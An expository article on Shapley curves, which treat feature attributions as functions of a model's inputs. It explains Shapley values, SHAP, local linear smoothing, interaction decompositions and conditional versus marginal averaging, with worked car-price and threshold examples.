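# Shapley curves: feature attributions as functions of a model's inputs

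## Shapley values, SHAP and regression by smoothing

A Shapley curve is a function that gives one input's contribution to a predicted outcome at every combination of input values. It combines Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing payoffs with nonparametric regression, which estimates relationships without assuming a formula for them. Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022) named the function and developed its first full statistical theory in *Shapley Curves*.

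Shapley curves help explain black-box models such as deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees. These models often predict well, but a user who sees the inputs and the prediction learns little about how one led to the other. For example, a model might estimate the price of a used car from its engine power and age. A dealer may want to know how much engine power contributed to the estimate for a particular car, how that contribution changes with engine power, and whether it differs between old and new cars.

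In a linear model f(x) = β_0 + β_1x_1 + … + β_dx_d, the term β_ix_i is a natural measure of what input i contributes to the prediction at x. This measure implicitly compares the input's actual value with zero, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, and zero is an odd baseline for an input such as a car's engine power. Tree ensembles and neural networks involve too many operations for anyone to read an input's role off the parameters, so an explanation has to start from the predictions.

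### Dividing a payoff among players

Cooperative game theory, Shapley's field, studies what groups of players can earn together. A game has a set N of d players and a payoff function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every group S of players, including the empty group. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The company wants to credit each employee with part of the profit, which is difficult because what one employee adds depends on who else is there.

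Shapley's answer was to average over the possibilities. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the calculation in terms of a random line-up. Arrange the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and credit each player with the change in payoff that comes from joining the players ahead in the line. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change:

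φ_i(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after i. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

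To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a game has two players and the payoff is 10 with neither player present, 14 with player 1 alone, 12 with player 2 alone and 20 with both.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, then player 2 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| Player 2, then player 1 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The Shapley values are 6 and 4. They sum to 10, the gain from the empty group's 10 to the full group's 20. Each player adds more by arriving second, because the two together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. The averaging splits that extra between them.

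A player's value can differ a good deal from its apparent size. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. The large party turns a losing group into a winning one only if it joins third or fourth of the six, so its value is 1/3. Each small party's value is 2/15, and all these values are close to the parties' shares of the seats. If two parties instead have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, every one-seat party has a value of 0.1, ten times its share of the seats, because the two large parties compete for its vote.

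Shapley also proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. In the form that Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, give them, they are:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the payoff with everyone present minus the payoff with nobody present.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group have the same value.
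- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two games.

The two-player example shows why these conditions allow only one way to divide the payoff. After subtracting the starting 10, the game is the sum of three simpler games. The first is worth 4 whenever player 1 is present, the second is worth 2 whenever player 2 is present, and the third is worth 4 only when both are. Player 2 is a null player in the first game, so player 1 gets the whole 4. Likewise, player 2 gets the whole 2 in the second. Symmetry and efficiency split the 4 in the third game equally. By linearity, each player's shares add up, giving 4 + 2 = 6 for player 1 and 2 + 2 = 4 for player 2.

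Linearity is the hardest condition to justify as fair. Serrano regards its simpler form, additivity, as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced linearity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a player's value depend only on what that player adds to each group, and the Shapley value was still the only solution.

### From players to inputs

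Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to prediction models under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). At least three earlier methods had used Shapley's formula for this purpose, but SHAP became the standard. Whitehouse and colleagues count it among the most common measures of variable importance in industry and research.

SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players in a game and its prediction as the payoff. A game must have a payoff for every subset of players, but most models run only when all their inputs have values. Lundberg and Lee therefore define a subset's payoff as the model's expected prediction given the observed values of the inputs in that subset. The empty subset's payoff is the average prediction, which they call the base value, and the full set's payoff is the prediction itself.

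Imagine that the car-price model covers a population of ten cars, with predictions in thousands of euros:

| | New | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful engine | 1 car at 20 | 2 cars at 11 |
| Weak engine | 4 cars at 10 | 3 cars at 6 |

The average prediction is 10 over all ten cars, 14 over the three powerful ones and 12 over the five new ones, and the prediction for the powerful new car is 20. These are the payoffs of the two-player game, so SHAP assigns 6 to the engine and 4 to the car's age. For a powerful old car the payoffs are 10, 14, 8 and 11, and the same calculation gives 3.5 for the engine and −2.5 for age. The values again sum to the prediction minus the base value, which is now 11 − 10 = 1.

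SHAP thus returns one list of numbers per observation. The two cars have the same kind of engine, but the engine's contribution drops from 6 to 3.5 when the car is old. Answering the dealer's wider question requires a function of all the inputs together, which is called the Shapley curve.

Lundberg and Lee backed their choice with their own uniqueness theorem. It covers all explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each input present, and shows that only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy requires the base value and the numbers to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires an absent input to receive zero. Consistency requires that an input's number not fall when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

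*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that the theorem does not determine which payoff function to use. Chen and colleagues show that this choice can greatly affect the attributions. They take a linear model in which one input is a person's gender, and represent absent inputs by setting them to zero. For the same man and the same prediction, being male contributes nothing if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. Averaging over a population avoids this dependence on coding, but there is more than one way to average when inputs are correlated.

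### The regression function and its components

SHAP values usually explain a fitted model, meaning a prediction function estimated from data. Sometimes, though, the user wants to understand the process that produced the data. Whitehouse and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding which of a patient's attributes should affect whether to prescribe a risky drug. The doctor needs to know how those attributes relate to the patient's outcome, and an accurate explanation of a poor model would be little help.

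Miftachov and colleagues take this second view. They write the outcome Y as

Y = m(X) + ε

where X is the list of inputs and ε is noise that averages zero at every value of X. The regression function m(x) is then the true average outcome among cases with inputs x. For cars, it is the average price that cars of a given power and age actually fetch, whatever any model predicts.

Shapley's formula also needs payoffs for incomplete sets of inputs. For a subset s of the inputs, the component m_s(x_s) is the expected outcome when only the inputs in s are known:

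m_s(x_s) = E(Y | X_s = x_s)

If the figures in the ten-car table were true average prices instead of predictions, the components at the powerful new car would be 10, 14, 12 and 20. The component for engine power alone averages over the ages of powerful cars. Two of the three powerful cars are old, so this component is 14, well below the average price of 20 for a powerful new car. With d inputs there are 2^d components, from the overall mean E(Y), which uses no inputs, to m(x), which uses them all.

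### Local linear smoothing

In the ten-car example, each component is an ordinary average over a group of cars. But real engine power varies continuously, so a dataset may contain only one car with 143 horsepower, or none. An average over exact matches would be very noisy or impossible to compute. A smoother also uses nearby observations, on the assumption that the regression function changes gradually.

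Miftachov and colleagues rely on local linear smoothing, whose large-sample behaviour Fan (1993), in *Local Linear Regression Smoothers and Their Minimax Efficiencies*, worked out in detail. With one input, the estimate of m at a target point x_0 takes four steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth h, which sets the width of the neighbourhood around x_0.
2. Give each observation i the weight K((X_i − x_0)/h). The kernel K is a function with a peak at zero, so observations close to x_0 count most and distant ones count little or not at all.
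3. Fit a straight line to the weighted data, by finding the a and b that minimise Σ_i (Y_i − a − b(X_i − x_0))² K((X_i − x_0)/h).
4. Read off the height of the line at x_0, which is a. This is the estimate of m(x_0).

The procedure then repeats at the next target point, with new weights and a new line. Because each point has its own line, the estimates can trace a curve of almost any smooth shape.

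A weighted average of the nearby outcomes would be simpler. Statisticians call it the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and it amounts to fitting a flat line in step 3. Its weakness is easiest to see at the edge of the data. Suppose the observations begin at an input of 0, and the outcomes at inputs 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 12 and 14. With weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted average at 0 is about 11.3, which is too high because all the neighbours lie on the side where outcomes are larger. A weighted straight line passes through all three points and gives the correct value of 10. A similar distortion arises inside the data wherever observations are denser on one side of the target than on the other, and Fan shows that the local line removes the leading term of this distortion.

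The bandwidth matters much more than the exact shape of the kernel. An estimate can go wrong through bias, which is the gap between its average over repeated samples and the truth, or through variance, which is its scatter from one sample to the next. The course chapter *Kernel regression estimation* gives approximations to both for the local linear smoother with one input:

bias ≈ ½ μ_2 h² m″(x)

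variance ≈ R σ²(x) / (n h f(x))

Here μ_2 and R are constants that depend on the kernel, m″(x) is the curvature of the regression function, σ²(x) is the variance of the noise, n is the sample size and f(x) is the density of observations around x. Halving the bandwidth cuts the bias to a quarter but doubles the variance, since each line is fitted to about half as many observations. Because the bias is proportional to the curvature, smoothing lowers peaks and fills in valleys. Estimates are least stable where data are scarce, for example among cars with unusually large engines, because the variance is inversely proportional to f(x).

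To judge a whole estimated curve, statisticians often use the mean integrated squared error, or MISE:

MISE = E ∫ (m̂(x) − m(x))² w(x) dx

The estimate is m̂, and w(x) sets how much each region counts. A common choice is the density f(x), so that errors matter most where most cases lie. At each point the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Squared bias is proportional to h⁴ and variance to 1/(nh). The bandwidth that minimizes the MISE is proportional to n^(−1/5), and the resulting MISE to n^(−4/5). With 32 times as much data, the best bandwidth is half as wide and the error is 16 times smaller. The same increase in data would make the squared error of a correctly specified straight-line regression 32 times smaller, so error falls more slowly when no formula is assumed.

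For regression functions with bounded curvature, n^(−4/5) is the fastest rate at which any method's worst-case squared error at a point can fall. Fan proved that the local linear smoother, with the best kernel and bandwidth, is at least 89.6% efficient in large samples, relative to the best worst-case performance that any estimator could achieve.

The ideal bandwidth depends on the unknown curvature and noise, so analysts have to estimate it. They often use cross-validation, in which they predict each observation from a fit that leaves it out and choose the bandwidth with the smallest total squared error.

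With several inputs, the smoother fits a plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a line, and neighbours must be close in every input. If 1,000 observations are spread evenly over the possible values, a window covering a fifth of the range of one input holds about 200 of them. A window covering a fifth of the range of each input holds about 40 with two inputs and about 8 with three. Components that involve many inputs are therefore much harder to estimate than components that involve one.

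## What a Shapley curve is

A Shapley curve results from applying Shapley's formula at every point x, with the components m_s(x_s) as payoffs. Miftachov and colleagues define the curve of input j as

φ_j(x) = Σ_{s ⊆ N∖{j}} [ |s|! (d − |s| − 1)! / d! ] × [ m_{s∪{j}}(x_{s∪{j}}) − m_s(x_s) ]

Here N is the set of all d inputs, and the weights are the same as in the original game. The second bracket is the change in the expected outcome when someone who knows the inputs in s also learns x_j. The curve's value at x is the average of this change over all orders in which someone could learn the d inputs.

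With two inputs the formula shortens to

φ_1(x_1, x_2) = ½ [m_1(x_1) − E(Y)] + ½ [m(x_1, x_2) − m_2(x_2)]

The first bracket depends on x_1 alone, but the second depends on x_2 as well. In general, φ_j is a function of all d inputs, even though it measures the contribution of only one. The word "curve" is a little misleading because, with two inputs, the graph is a surface. A line plot shows a slice of that surface, with the other input held fixed.

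If the figures for the ten cars are true average prices, each curve consists of just four values, in thousands of euros:

| Car | Average price | Engine | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, new | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Powerful, old | 11 | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Weak, new | 10 | −1.86 | 1.86 | 0 |
| Weak, old | 6 | −1.86 | −2.14 | −4 |

The contribution of a weak engine, unlike that of a powerful one, is the same whatever the car's age.

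In every row the contributions sum to the car's average price minus the overall average of 10. The same holds at every x, for any number of inputs:

φ_1(x) + … + φ_d(x) = m(x) − E(Y)

Learning the inputs one at a time, in any order, moves the expected outcome from E(Y) to m(x), so the changes add up to m(x) − E(Y). If we average each input's change over all orders, the averages therefore have the same sum.

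Each curve also averages to zero over the population. For the engine, weighting the four values by the number of cars gives 6 + 2 × 3.5 − 7 × 1.857 = 0. A Shapley curve is thus a comparison with the population, and it depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on m. A 150-horsepower engine may have a positive contribution among small city cars and a negative one among sports cars, even if the same function m gives the prices in both groups.

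The height of the curve is also different from a slope. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient of the function. If a powerful engine contributes 6, we can't infer from that how much a few more horsepower would add.

Miftachov and colleagues define the curve for every combination of inputs that can occur (the support). An input may be redundant in one region and indispensable in another, and a single importance score for the whole population would hide the difference. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) uses similar functions to study treatments that work better for some people than for others. Its local measures take a person's characteristics and return the importance of one variable for that person.

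### The fitted model and the population

The definition also works for a fitted model, with the model's prediction function m̂ in place of the true regression function m. The components are then average predictions, and the d curves sum to m̂(x) − E m̂(X), the prediction at x minus the average prediction. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes the Shapley value as a function of x for a fitted model in this way.

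An analyst can compute a fitted model's curve at any input, including a car that nobody has sold, because the model returns a prediction for any combination of values. The fitted function needs no further estimation, but the averages still require the distribution of the inputs, which usually comes from a sample.

Nobody can query the true m in this way. The data contain only noisy outcomes at a limited number of points, so analysts must estimate the population curve and allow for error in the estimate. Miftachov and colleagues study this population curve. Whitehouse and colleagues also study a population target, which they call the SHAP curve, but they average over the unknown inputs as if these were independent of the known ones. The two definitions agree when the inputs are independent.

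The choice between the two targets depends on what the user wants to know. If a bank's model has turned down a loan application, the applicant needs the fitted model's curve, because it explains that model, however poorly the model describes real borrowers. A developer looking for faults in a model also needs this curve. A company that wants to know which customer characteristics are associated with interest in its advertisements, an example from Whitehouse and colleagues, needs the population curve. Even the population curve only measures how useful an input is for prediction, so a large contribution from engine power would not prove that a bigger engine raises a car's price.

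The two curves can differ noticeably even when the model looks sensible. Suppose an analyst fits an additive rule to the ten cars by least squares and gets a base price of 5.2, plus 7 for a powerful engine and 5.4 for a new car. The rule's average price is exactly right for powerful cars, weak cars, new cars and old cars. But it has no term for the extra value of a powerful engine in a new car, so its price for a powerful new car is 17.6 instead of 20.

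| Contribution of a powerful engine | Population curve | Fitted model's curve |
|---|---|---|
| New car | 6 | 4.8 |
| Old car | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The fitted model's curve describes the rule correctly, but it greatly understates how much more a powerful engine contributes in a new car. The small remaining difference, between 4.8 and 4.1, comes from the correlation between engine power and age among these cars.

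Shapley values are linear, so the gap between the two curves is the Shapley curve of the model's error. At the powerful new car, the prediction is 2.4 too low. The formula splits this error equally, so the engine and the car's age each receive 1.2 too little. A model with small errors everywhere on the support therefore has curves close to the population curves. But two models with the same overall accuracy can have quite different curves if their errors occur in different places.

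*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that such disagreement is common across 93,510 comparisons covering tree, linear and neural models. Attributions often differed between classes, but they were perfectly correlated when models of the same class were trained on the same split of the data. An analyst who picks a tree model over a linear one for its accuracy is therefore also choosing which inputs appear as the reasons for its predictions.

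Researchers often read a fitted model's explanation as a finding about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes this habit in business research, where researchers turn a statement about how predictions vary with an input into one about how the outcome varies with it, typically without acknowledging the change. In the example of the ten cars, a reader of the additive rule's curve would wrongly conclude that the engine contributes almost as much in old cars as in new ones.

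### Main effects and shared interactions

The structure of a Shapley curve is easiest to see when the inputs are independent, meaning that the values of some give no information about the others. In that case, m_s(x_s) is the average of m when the inputs in s stay fixed and the others vary as they do in the whole population. The inputs for the ten cars are not independent, since two thirds of the powerful cars are old but only three sevenths of the weak ones are.

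The first step is to split the regression function into effects. With two inputs there are four:

- f_∅ = E(Y) is the overall average.
- f_1(x_1) = m_1(x_1) − E(Y) is the main effect of input 1.
- f_2(x_2) = m_2(x_2) − E(Y) is the main effect of input 2.
- f_12(x_1, x_2) = m(x_1, x_2) − m_1(x_1) − m_2(x_2) + E(Y) is their interaction, the part of m that the average and the two main effects leave over.

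For a general subset S, the effect is what remains of the component m_S after subtracting the effects of all smaller subsets of S. In one formula,

f_S(x_S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} m_T(x_T)

Statisticians call this split the functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948. When the inputs are independent, the effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of m(X) is the sum of the variances of the effects.

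The Shapley curve follows from these effects in four steps:

1. Adding the effects back together gives the components: m_s(x_s) = Σ_{T ⊆ s} f_T(x_T). The payoff of a subset s therefore includes the effect f_T exactly when s contains every input in T.
2. Let the inputs arrive in a random order. The effect f_T enters the payoff when the last input in T arrives, and the formula credits the whole effect to that input.
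3. Each input in T is equally likely to be the last. On average, then, each receives f_T(x_T)/|T|, and inputs outside T receive nothing.
4. Adding up what input j receives from all the effects gives its Shapley curve.

φ_j(x) = Σ_{S ∋ j} f_S(x_S) / |S|

The sum runs over every subset S that contains j. An input keeps its whole main effect, half of each interaction with one other input, a third of each interaction with two others, and so on. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, work through the case of three inputs, where

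φ_1(x) = f_1(x_1) + ½ f_12(x_1, x_2) + ½ f_13(x_1, x_3) + ⅓ f_123(x_1, x_2, x_3)

Game theorists have long known this equal division, and they call the value of each effect at a fixed x a Harsanyi dividend. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses the division to compare SHAP with many other explanation methods, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses it to write the Shapley value as a complete function for each input. The four steps are pure algebra, so they also hold for correlated inputs. But as Herren and colleagues note, the terms are functional ANOVA effects only if the inputs are independent. With correlated inputs, f_12 can differ from zero even when m contains no interaction.

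If there are no interactions, each curve depends only on its own input. Miftachov and colleagues consider the additive model m(x) = C + g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d), in which every g_j averages to zero. If the inputs are independent, the curve for input j is φ_j(x) = g_j(x_j). This is also the input's partial dependence, the average outcome as that input varies. In a linear model, the curve becomes β_j (x_j − E(X_j)). The baseline is therefore the input's population average instead of zero, which avoids comparing a car's engine with an engine of no power.

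With independent inputs, only interactions can make φ_j depend on the other inputs. Some interactions in a fitted model may come from the type of model more than from the data. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average degree of interaction in four kinds of classifier on four datasets. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar cases in the training data, contained a great deal of interaction, yet it tended to be less accurate than an additive model, which has none. In the experiments by Ferrere and colleagues, main effects and two-way interactions often captured most of the variance of a model's output. φ_j is then close to the main effect of j plus half of its two-way interactions.

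Dividing each interaction equally among its inputs loses information at a single point. If two inputs each have a Shapley value of 2, these could come from two main effects of 2 or one interaction of 4. An input that takes part in several interactions can have a value of zero if its positive and negative shares cancel out.

Knowing the whole curve removes this ambiguity. Averaging φ_1 over the other inputs, with x_1 fixed, removes the interactions and leaves the main effect f_1(x_1). With two inputs, the interaction is then twice the difference between φ_1 and f_1. With more inputs, averaging over all but two of them isolates the two-way interactions in the same way, and averaging over fewer inputs isolates the higher-order ones.

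### What counts as an interaction

This calculation works because each interaction averages to zero over each of its inputs separately. If x_2 stays fixed at any value and x_1 varies over the population, f_12 averages to zero, and the same is true if x_1 stays fixed and x_2 varies. The definition of f_12 guarantees this when the inputs are independent.

An analyst who starts from a ready-made formula has no such guarantee. Suppose m = g_1 + g_2 + g_12, where g_1 depends only on x_1, g_2 only on x_2, and g_12 on both.

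There are many ways to write the same function in this form. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, illustrate the problem with a product of two inputs. For any numbers a and b,

x_1x_2 = (x_1 − a)(x_2 − b) + bx_1 + ax_2 − ab

Both sides give the same predictions, but the main effects on the right depend on the choice of a and b. Requiring each term to average to zero overall does not make this choice unique. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and a = 0, then the interaction x_1(x_2 − b) and the main effect bx_1 both average to zero for every b, so the main effect of input 1 could be arbitrarily large.

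A preprint of *Shapley Curves* runs into this problem. For independent inputs, Miftachov and colleagues assume there that g_1, g_2 and g_12 each have an overall mean of zero, and they simplify the curve to

φ_1(x) = g_1(x_1) + ½ g_12(x_1, x_2)

This condition is too weak. A counterexample is g_12 = x_1²x_2 with g_1 = g_2 = 0, where the inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of g_12 is E(X_1²) × E(X_2) = 1 × 0 = 0, as the condition requires. But its average over x_1 with x_2 fixed is x_2, which is generally not zero.

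The components are E(Y) = 0, m_1(x_1) = 0, m_2(x_2) = x_2 and m(x_1, x_2) = x_1²x_2. The definition of the curve therefore gives

φ_1(x) = ½ [0 − 0] + ½ [x_1²x_2 − x_2] = ½ (x_1² − 1) x_2

φ_2(x) = ½ [x_2 − 0] + ½ [x_1²x_2 − 0] = ½ (x_1² + 1) x_2

The shortcut would give ½ x_1²x_2 for both. At x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, the correct values are 0 and 2, but the shortcut gives 1 and 1. Both pairs sum to 2, which is m(x) − E(Y), so checking the sum would not expose the mistake.

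Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of splitting a function into such terms corresponds to some payoff rule, and that dividing the terms equally gives the Shapley values for that rule. The shortcut here corresponds to a rule in which knowing x_2 alone has a payoff of zero, even though someone who knows only x_2 should expect an outcome of x_2.

The remedy is to move the average over x_1 out of the interaction and into the main effect of input 2. This gives f_2 = x_2 and f_12 = (x_1² − 1)x_2. The new interaction averages to zero over each input, and equal division now gives the correct curves. The journal version of *Shapley Curves* avoids the error by printing a longer formula:

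φ_1(x) = g_1(x_1) + ½ [g_12(x_1, x_2) − E g_12(X_1, x_2) + E g_12(x_1, X_2)]

The two extra averages make the correction automatically. If g_12 averages to zero over each input separately, they vanish and the shortcut is valid.

### A threshold example

Miftachov and colleagues also derive the curves for a threshold model, in which the effect of one input depends on whether another is above or below a cutoff C:

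m(x_1, x_2) = {ψ + θ·I(x_2 ≤ C)} x_1

The indicator I(x_2 ≤ C) is 1 if x_2 is at or below the cutoff and 0 otherwise. Economists have used such models for economic growth, which may follow a different pattern in countries whose initial endowment exceeds some threshold.

Let the inputs be independent, with ψ = 1, θ = 2, P(X_2 ≤ C) = 0.5 and E(X_1) = 3. The outcome is then 3x_1 below the threshold and x_1 above it. Someone who does not know x_2 expects 2x_1, so the overall average is 2 × 3 = 6. At x_1 = 5 the components are:

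| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known, E(Y) | 6 | 6 |
| Only x_1 known, m_1 | 10 | 10 |
| Only x_2 known, m_2 | 9 | 3 |
| Both known, m | 15 | 5 |

Below the threshold, the Shapley formula gives

φ_1 = ½ (10 − 6) + ½ (15 − 9) = 5

φ_2 = ½ (9 − 6) + ½ (15 − 10) = 4

These sum to 9, which is 15 − 6. Above the threshold,

φ_1 = ½ (10 − 6) + ½ (5 − 3) = 3

φ_2 = ½ (3 − 6) + ½ (5 − 10) = −4

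These sum to −1, which is 5 − 6. The contribution of input 1 falls from 5 to 3 when x_2 crosses the threshold, although x_1 is 5 in both cases.

The main effects and the interaction explain the change. At x_1 = 5, the main effect of input 1 is 10 − 6 = 4. The main effect of input 2 is 3 below the threshold and −3 above it, and the interaction is 2 below and −2 above. Each input's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of the interaction. For input 1, this is 4 + 1 = 5 below the threshold and 4 − 1 = 3 above it. For input 2, it is 3 + 1 = 4 below and −3 − 1 = −4 above.

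For any x_1, the general formulas of Miftachov and colleagues reduce to:

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| φ_1(x) | 2.5 (x_1 − 3) | 1.5 (x_1 − 3) |
| φ_2(x) | 0.5 (x_1 + 3) | −0.5 (x_1 + 3) |

At x_1 = 3, the contribution of input 1 is zero on both sides of the threshold, even though the outcome depends heavily on x_1. This is because 3 is the average value of x_1, so learning that x_1 = 3 does not change the expected outcome. The contribution of input 2 grows in size as x_1 rises above 3, because the threshold affects the outcome more when x_1 is large.

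The slopes in the first row also differ from those of the regression function. Below the threshold, one more unit of x_1 raises the average outcome by 3 but raises φ_1 by only 2.5. Above it, one more unit raises the average outcome by 1 and φ_1 by 1.5. Shapley curves assign half of the interaction to input 2, so each slope of φ_1 is midway between the regression function's slope on that side of the threshold and the average slope of 2. A user who read the slope of φ_1 as the effect of raising x_1 would underestimate that effect below the threshold and overestimate it above.

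## How correlated inputs change the curve

Among the ten cars, two thirds of those with a powerful engine are old, so a dealer who learns that a car has a powerful engine also learns something about its probable age. The Shapley curves of Miftachov and colleagues include this indirect information in the engine's contribution. Many other researchers leave it out, and so does the most widely used SHAP software. The two approaches can give very different curves when inputs are strongly correlated.

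### Two ways to average over unknown inputs

Let x_s be the values of the known inputs and X_{−s} the unknown inputs. The conditional value function averages over the unknown inputs among cases that share the known values:

v_cond(s) = E[m(X) | X_s = x_s] = ∫ m(x_s, x_{−s}) f(x_{−s} | x_s) dx_{−s}

This is the component m_s(x_s) from the definition of the curve. The marginal value function also holds the known values fixed, but it draws the unknown ones from the whole population:

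v_marg(s) = E[m(x_s, X_{−s})] = ∫ m(x_s, x_{−s}) f(x_{−s}) dx_{−s}

The formulas differ only in the density, which is f(x_{−s} | x_s) for conditional averaging and f(x_{−s}) for marginal averaging. If the inputs are independent, these densities are equal, so the value functions and the curves are the same. Marginal averaging ignores the dependence between known and unknown inputs but keeps the dependence among the unknown inputs, because it draws them together. Some papers call conditional averaging "observational" or "on-manifold" and marginal averaging "interventional" or "off-manifold".

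For a powerful engine in a car of unknown age, the conditional payoff is 14, as before. Half of all ten cars are new, so the marginal payoff is ½ × 20 + ½ × 11 = 15.5. For a new car with an unknown engine, the payoffs are 12 and 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13. Shapley's formula then gives these contributions, in thousands of euros:

| Car | Engine, conditional | Engine, marginal | Age, conditional | Age, marginal |
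|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, new | 6 | 6.25 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Powerful, old | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Weak, new | −1.86 | −2.5 | 1.86 | 2.5 |
| Weak, old | −1.86 | −1.75 | −2.14 | −2.25 |

The marginal contributions also sum to the car's price minus the overall average. A powerful engine contributes more under marginal averaging, which ignores that such engines are mostly in old cars.

### Two correlated inputs in a linear model

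Let X_1 and X_2 be standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, and let m(x) = β_1x_1 + β_2x_2. Someone who knows only x_1 should expect the other input to be ρx_1, and the reverse holds for x_2. The payoffs are:

| Known inputs | Conditional payoff | Marginal payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x_1 | β_1x_1 + ρβ_2x_1 | β_1x_1 |
| x_2 | β_2x_2 + ρβ_1x_2 | β_2x_2 |
| Both | β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 | β_1x_1 + β_2x_2 |

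The conditional curve of input 1 is therefore

φ_1(x) = ½ [β_1x_1 + ρβ_2x_1] + ½ [β_1x_1 − ρβ_1x_2] = β_1x_1 + (ρ/2)(β_2x_1 − β_1x_2)

and the marginal curve is simply

φ_1(x) = ½ β_1x_1 + ½ β_1x_1 = β_1x_1

The extra term in the conditional curve appears in φ_2 with the opposite sign, so it transfers credit between the inputs. If the coefficients are 2 and 3 and both inputs equal 1, the marginal contributions are 2 and 3 at any correlation. The conditional contributions are 2.4 and 2.6 at ρ = 0.8, and both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues observed the same sharing of credit in simulations with three inputs (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020).

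The conditional curve of input 1 also depends on x_2, although the function contains no interaction. The same happens in any additive model m = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) whose terms average to zero. Miftachov and colleagues show that the curve is then

φ_1(x) = g_1(x_1) + ½ [E{g_2(X_2) | X_1 = x_1} − E{g_1(X_1) | X_2 = x_2}]

The marginal curve is g_1(x_1) alone. Under marginal averaging, a curve can vary with the other inputs only if the function contains an interaction, but under conditional averaging it can vary without one if the inputs are correlated.

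The sharpest disagreement arises when the function does not use an input at all. With β_1 = 0, β_2 = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the function is m(x) = x_2. The marginal curves are 0 and x_2. The conditional curves are

φ_1(x) = 0.4x_1 and φ_2(x) = x_2 − 0.4x_1

so the unused input has a curve with a slope of 0.4. Consider a case with x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 0. Its outcome is exactly average, and both marginal contributions are zero. The conditional contributions are 0.8 and −0.8. Someone who learns x_1 first raises the expected outcome to 1.6 and drops it back to 0 on learning x_2. Someone who learns x_2 first never changes the expected outcome. The Shapley formula averages the two orders.

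Conditional curves therefore depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Leaving x_1 off the list changes the curve of input 2 from x_2 − 0.4x_1 to x_2, although the function is the same. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this with health survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received conditional credit and the relative importance of the other inputs fell, but its marginal credit was zero.

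### Setting the model's inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to credit an input that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is the function f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 with two binary inputs that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Conditional averaging gives ¼ to each input, while marginal averaging gives the whole ½ to input 1.

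The conditional result satisfies Shapley's null-player axiom, which gives zero to a player who adds nothing to the game. Input 2 adds something to the conditional game because x_2 reveals x_1, even though the model ignores input 2. Janzing and colleagues accept this but argue that users care about whether the model itself depends on an input.

Their case for marginal averaging treats a fitted model as a device whose inputs someone can set. They separate a real attribute, such as a car's engine power, from the number that a user enters into the program. Entering a higher engine power does not change the entry for age, so the remaining entries keep their usual distribution. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X_s = x_s) means setting inputs to given values instead of observing them there. The average output after such an intervention is

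E[f(X) | do(X_s = x_s)] = E[f(x_s, X_{−s})]

which is the marginal value function. The derivation needs no knowledge of how engine power and age are related in real cars.

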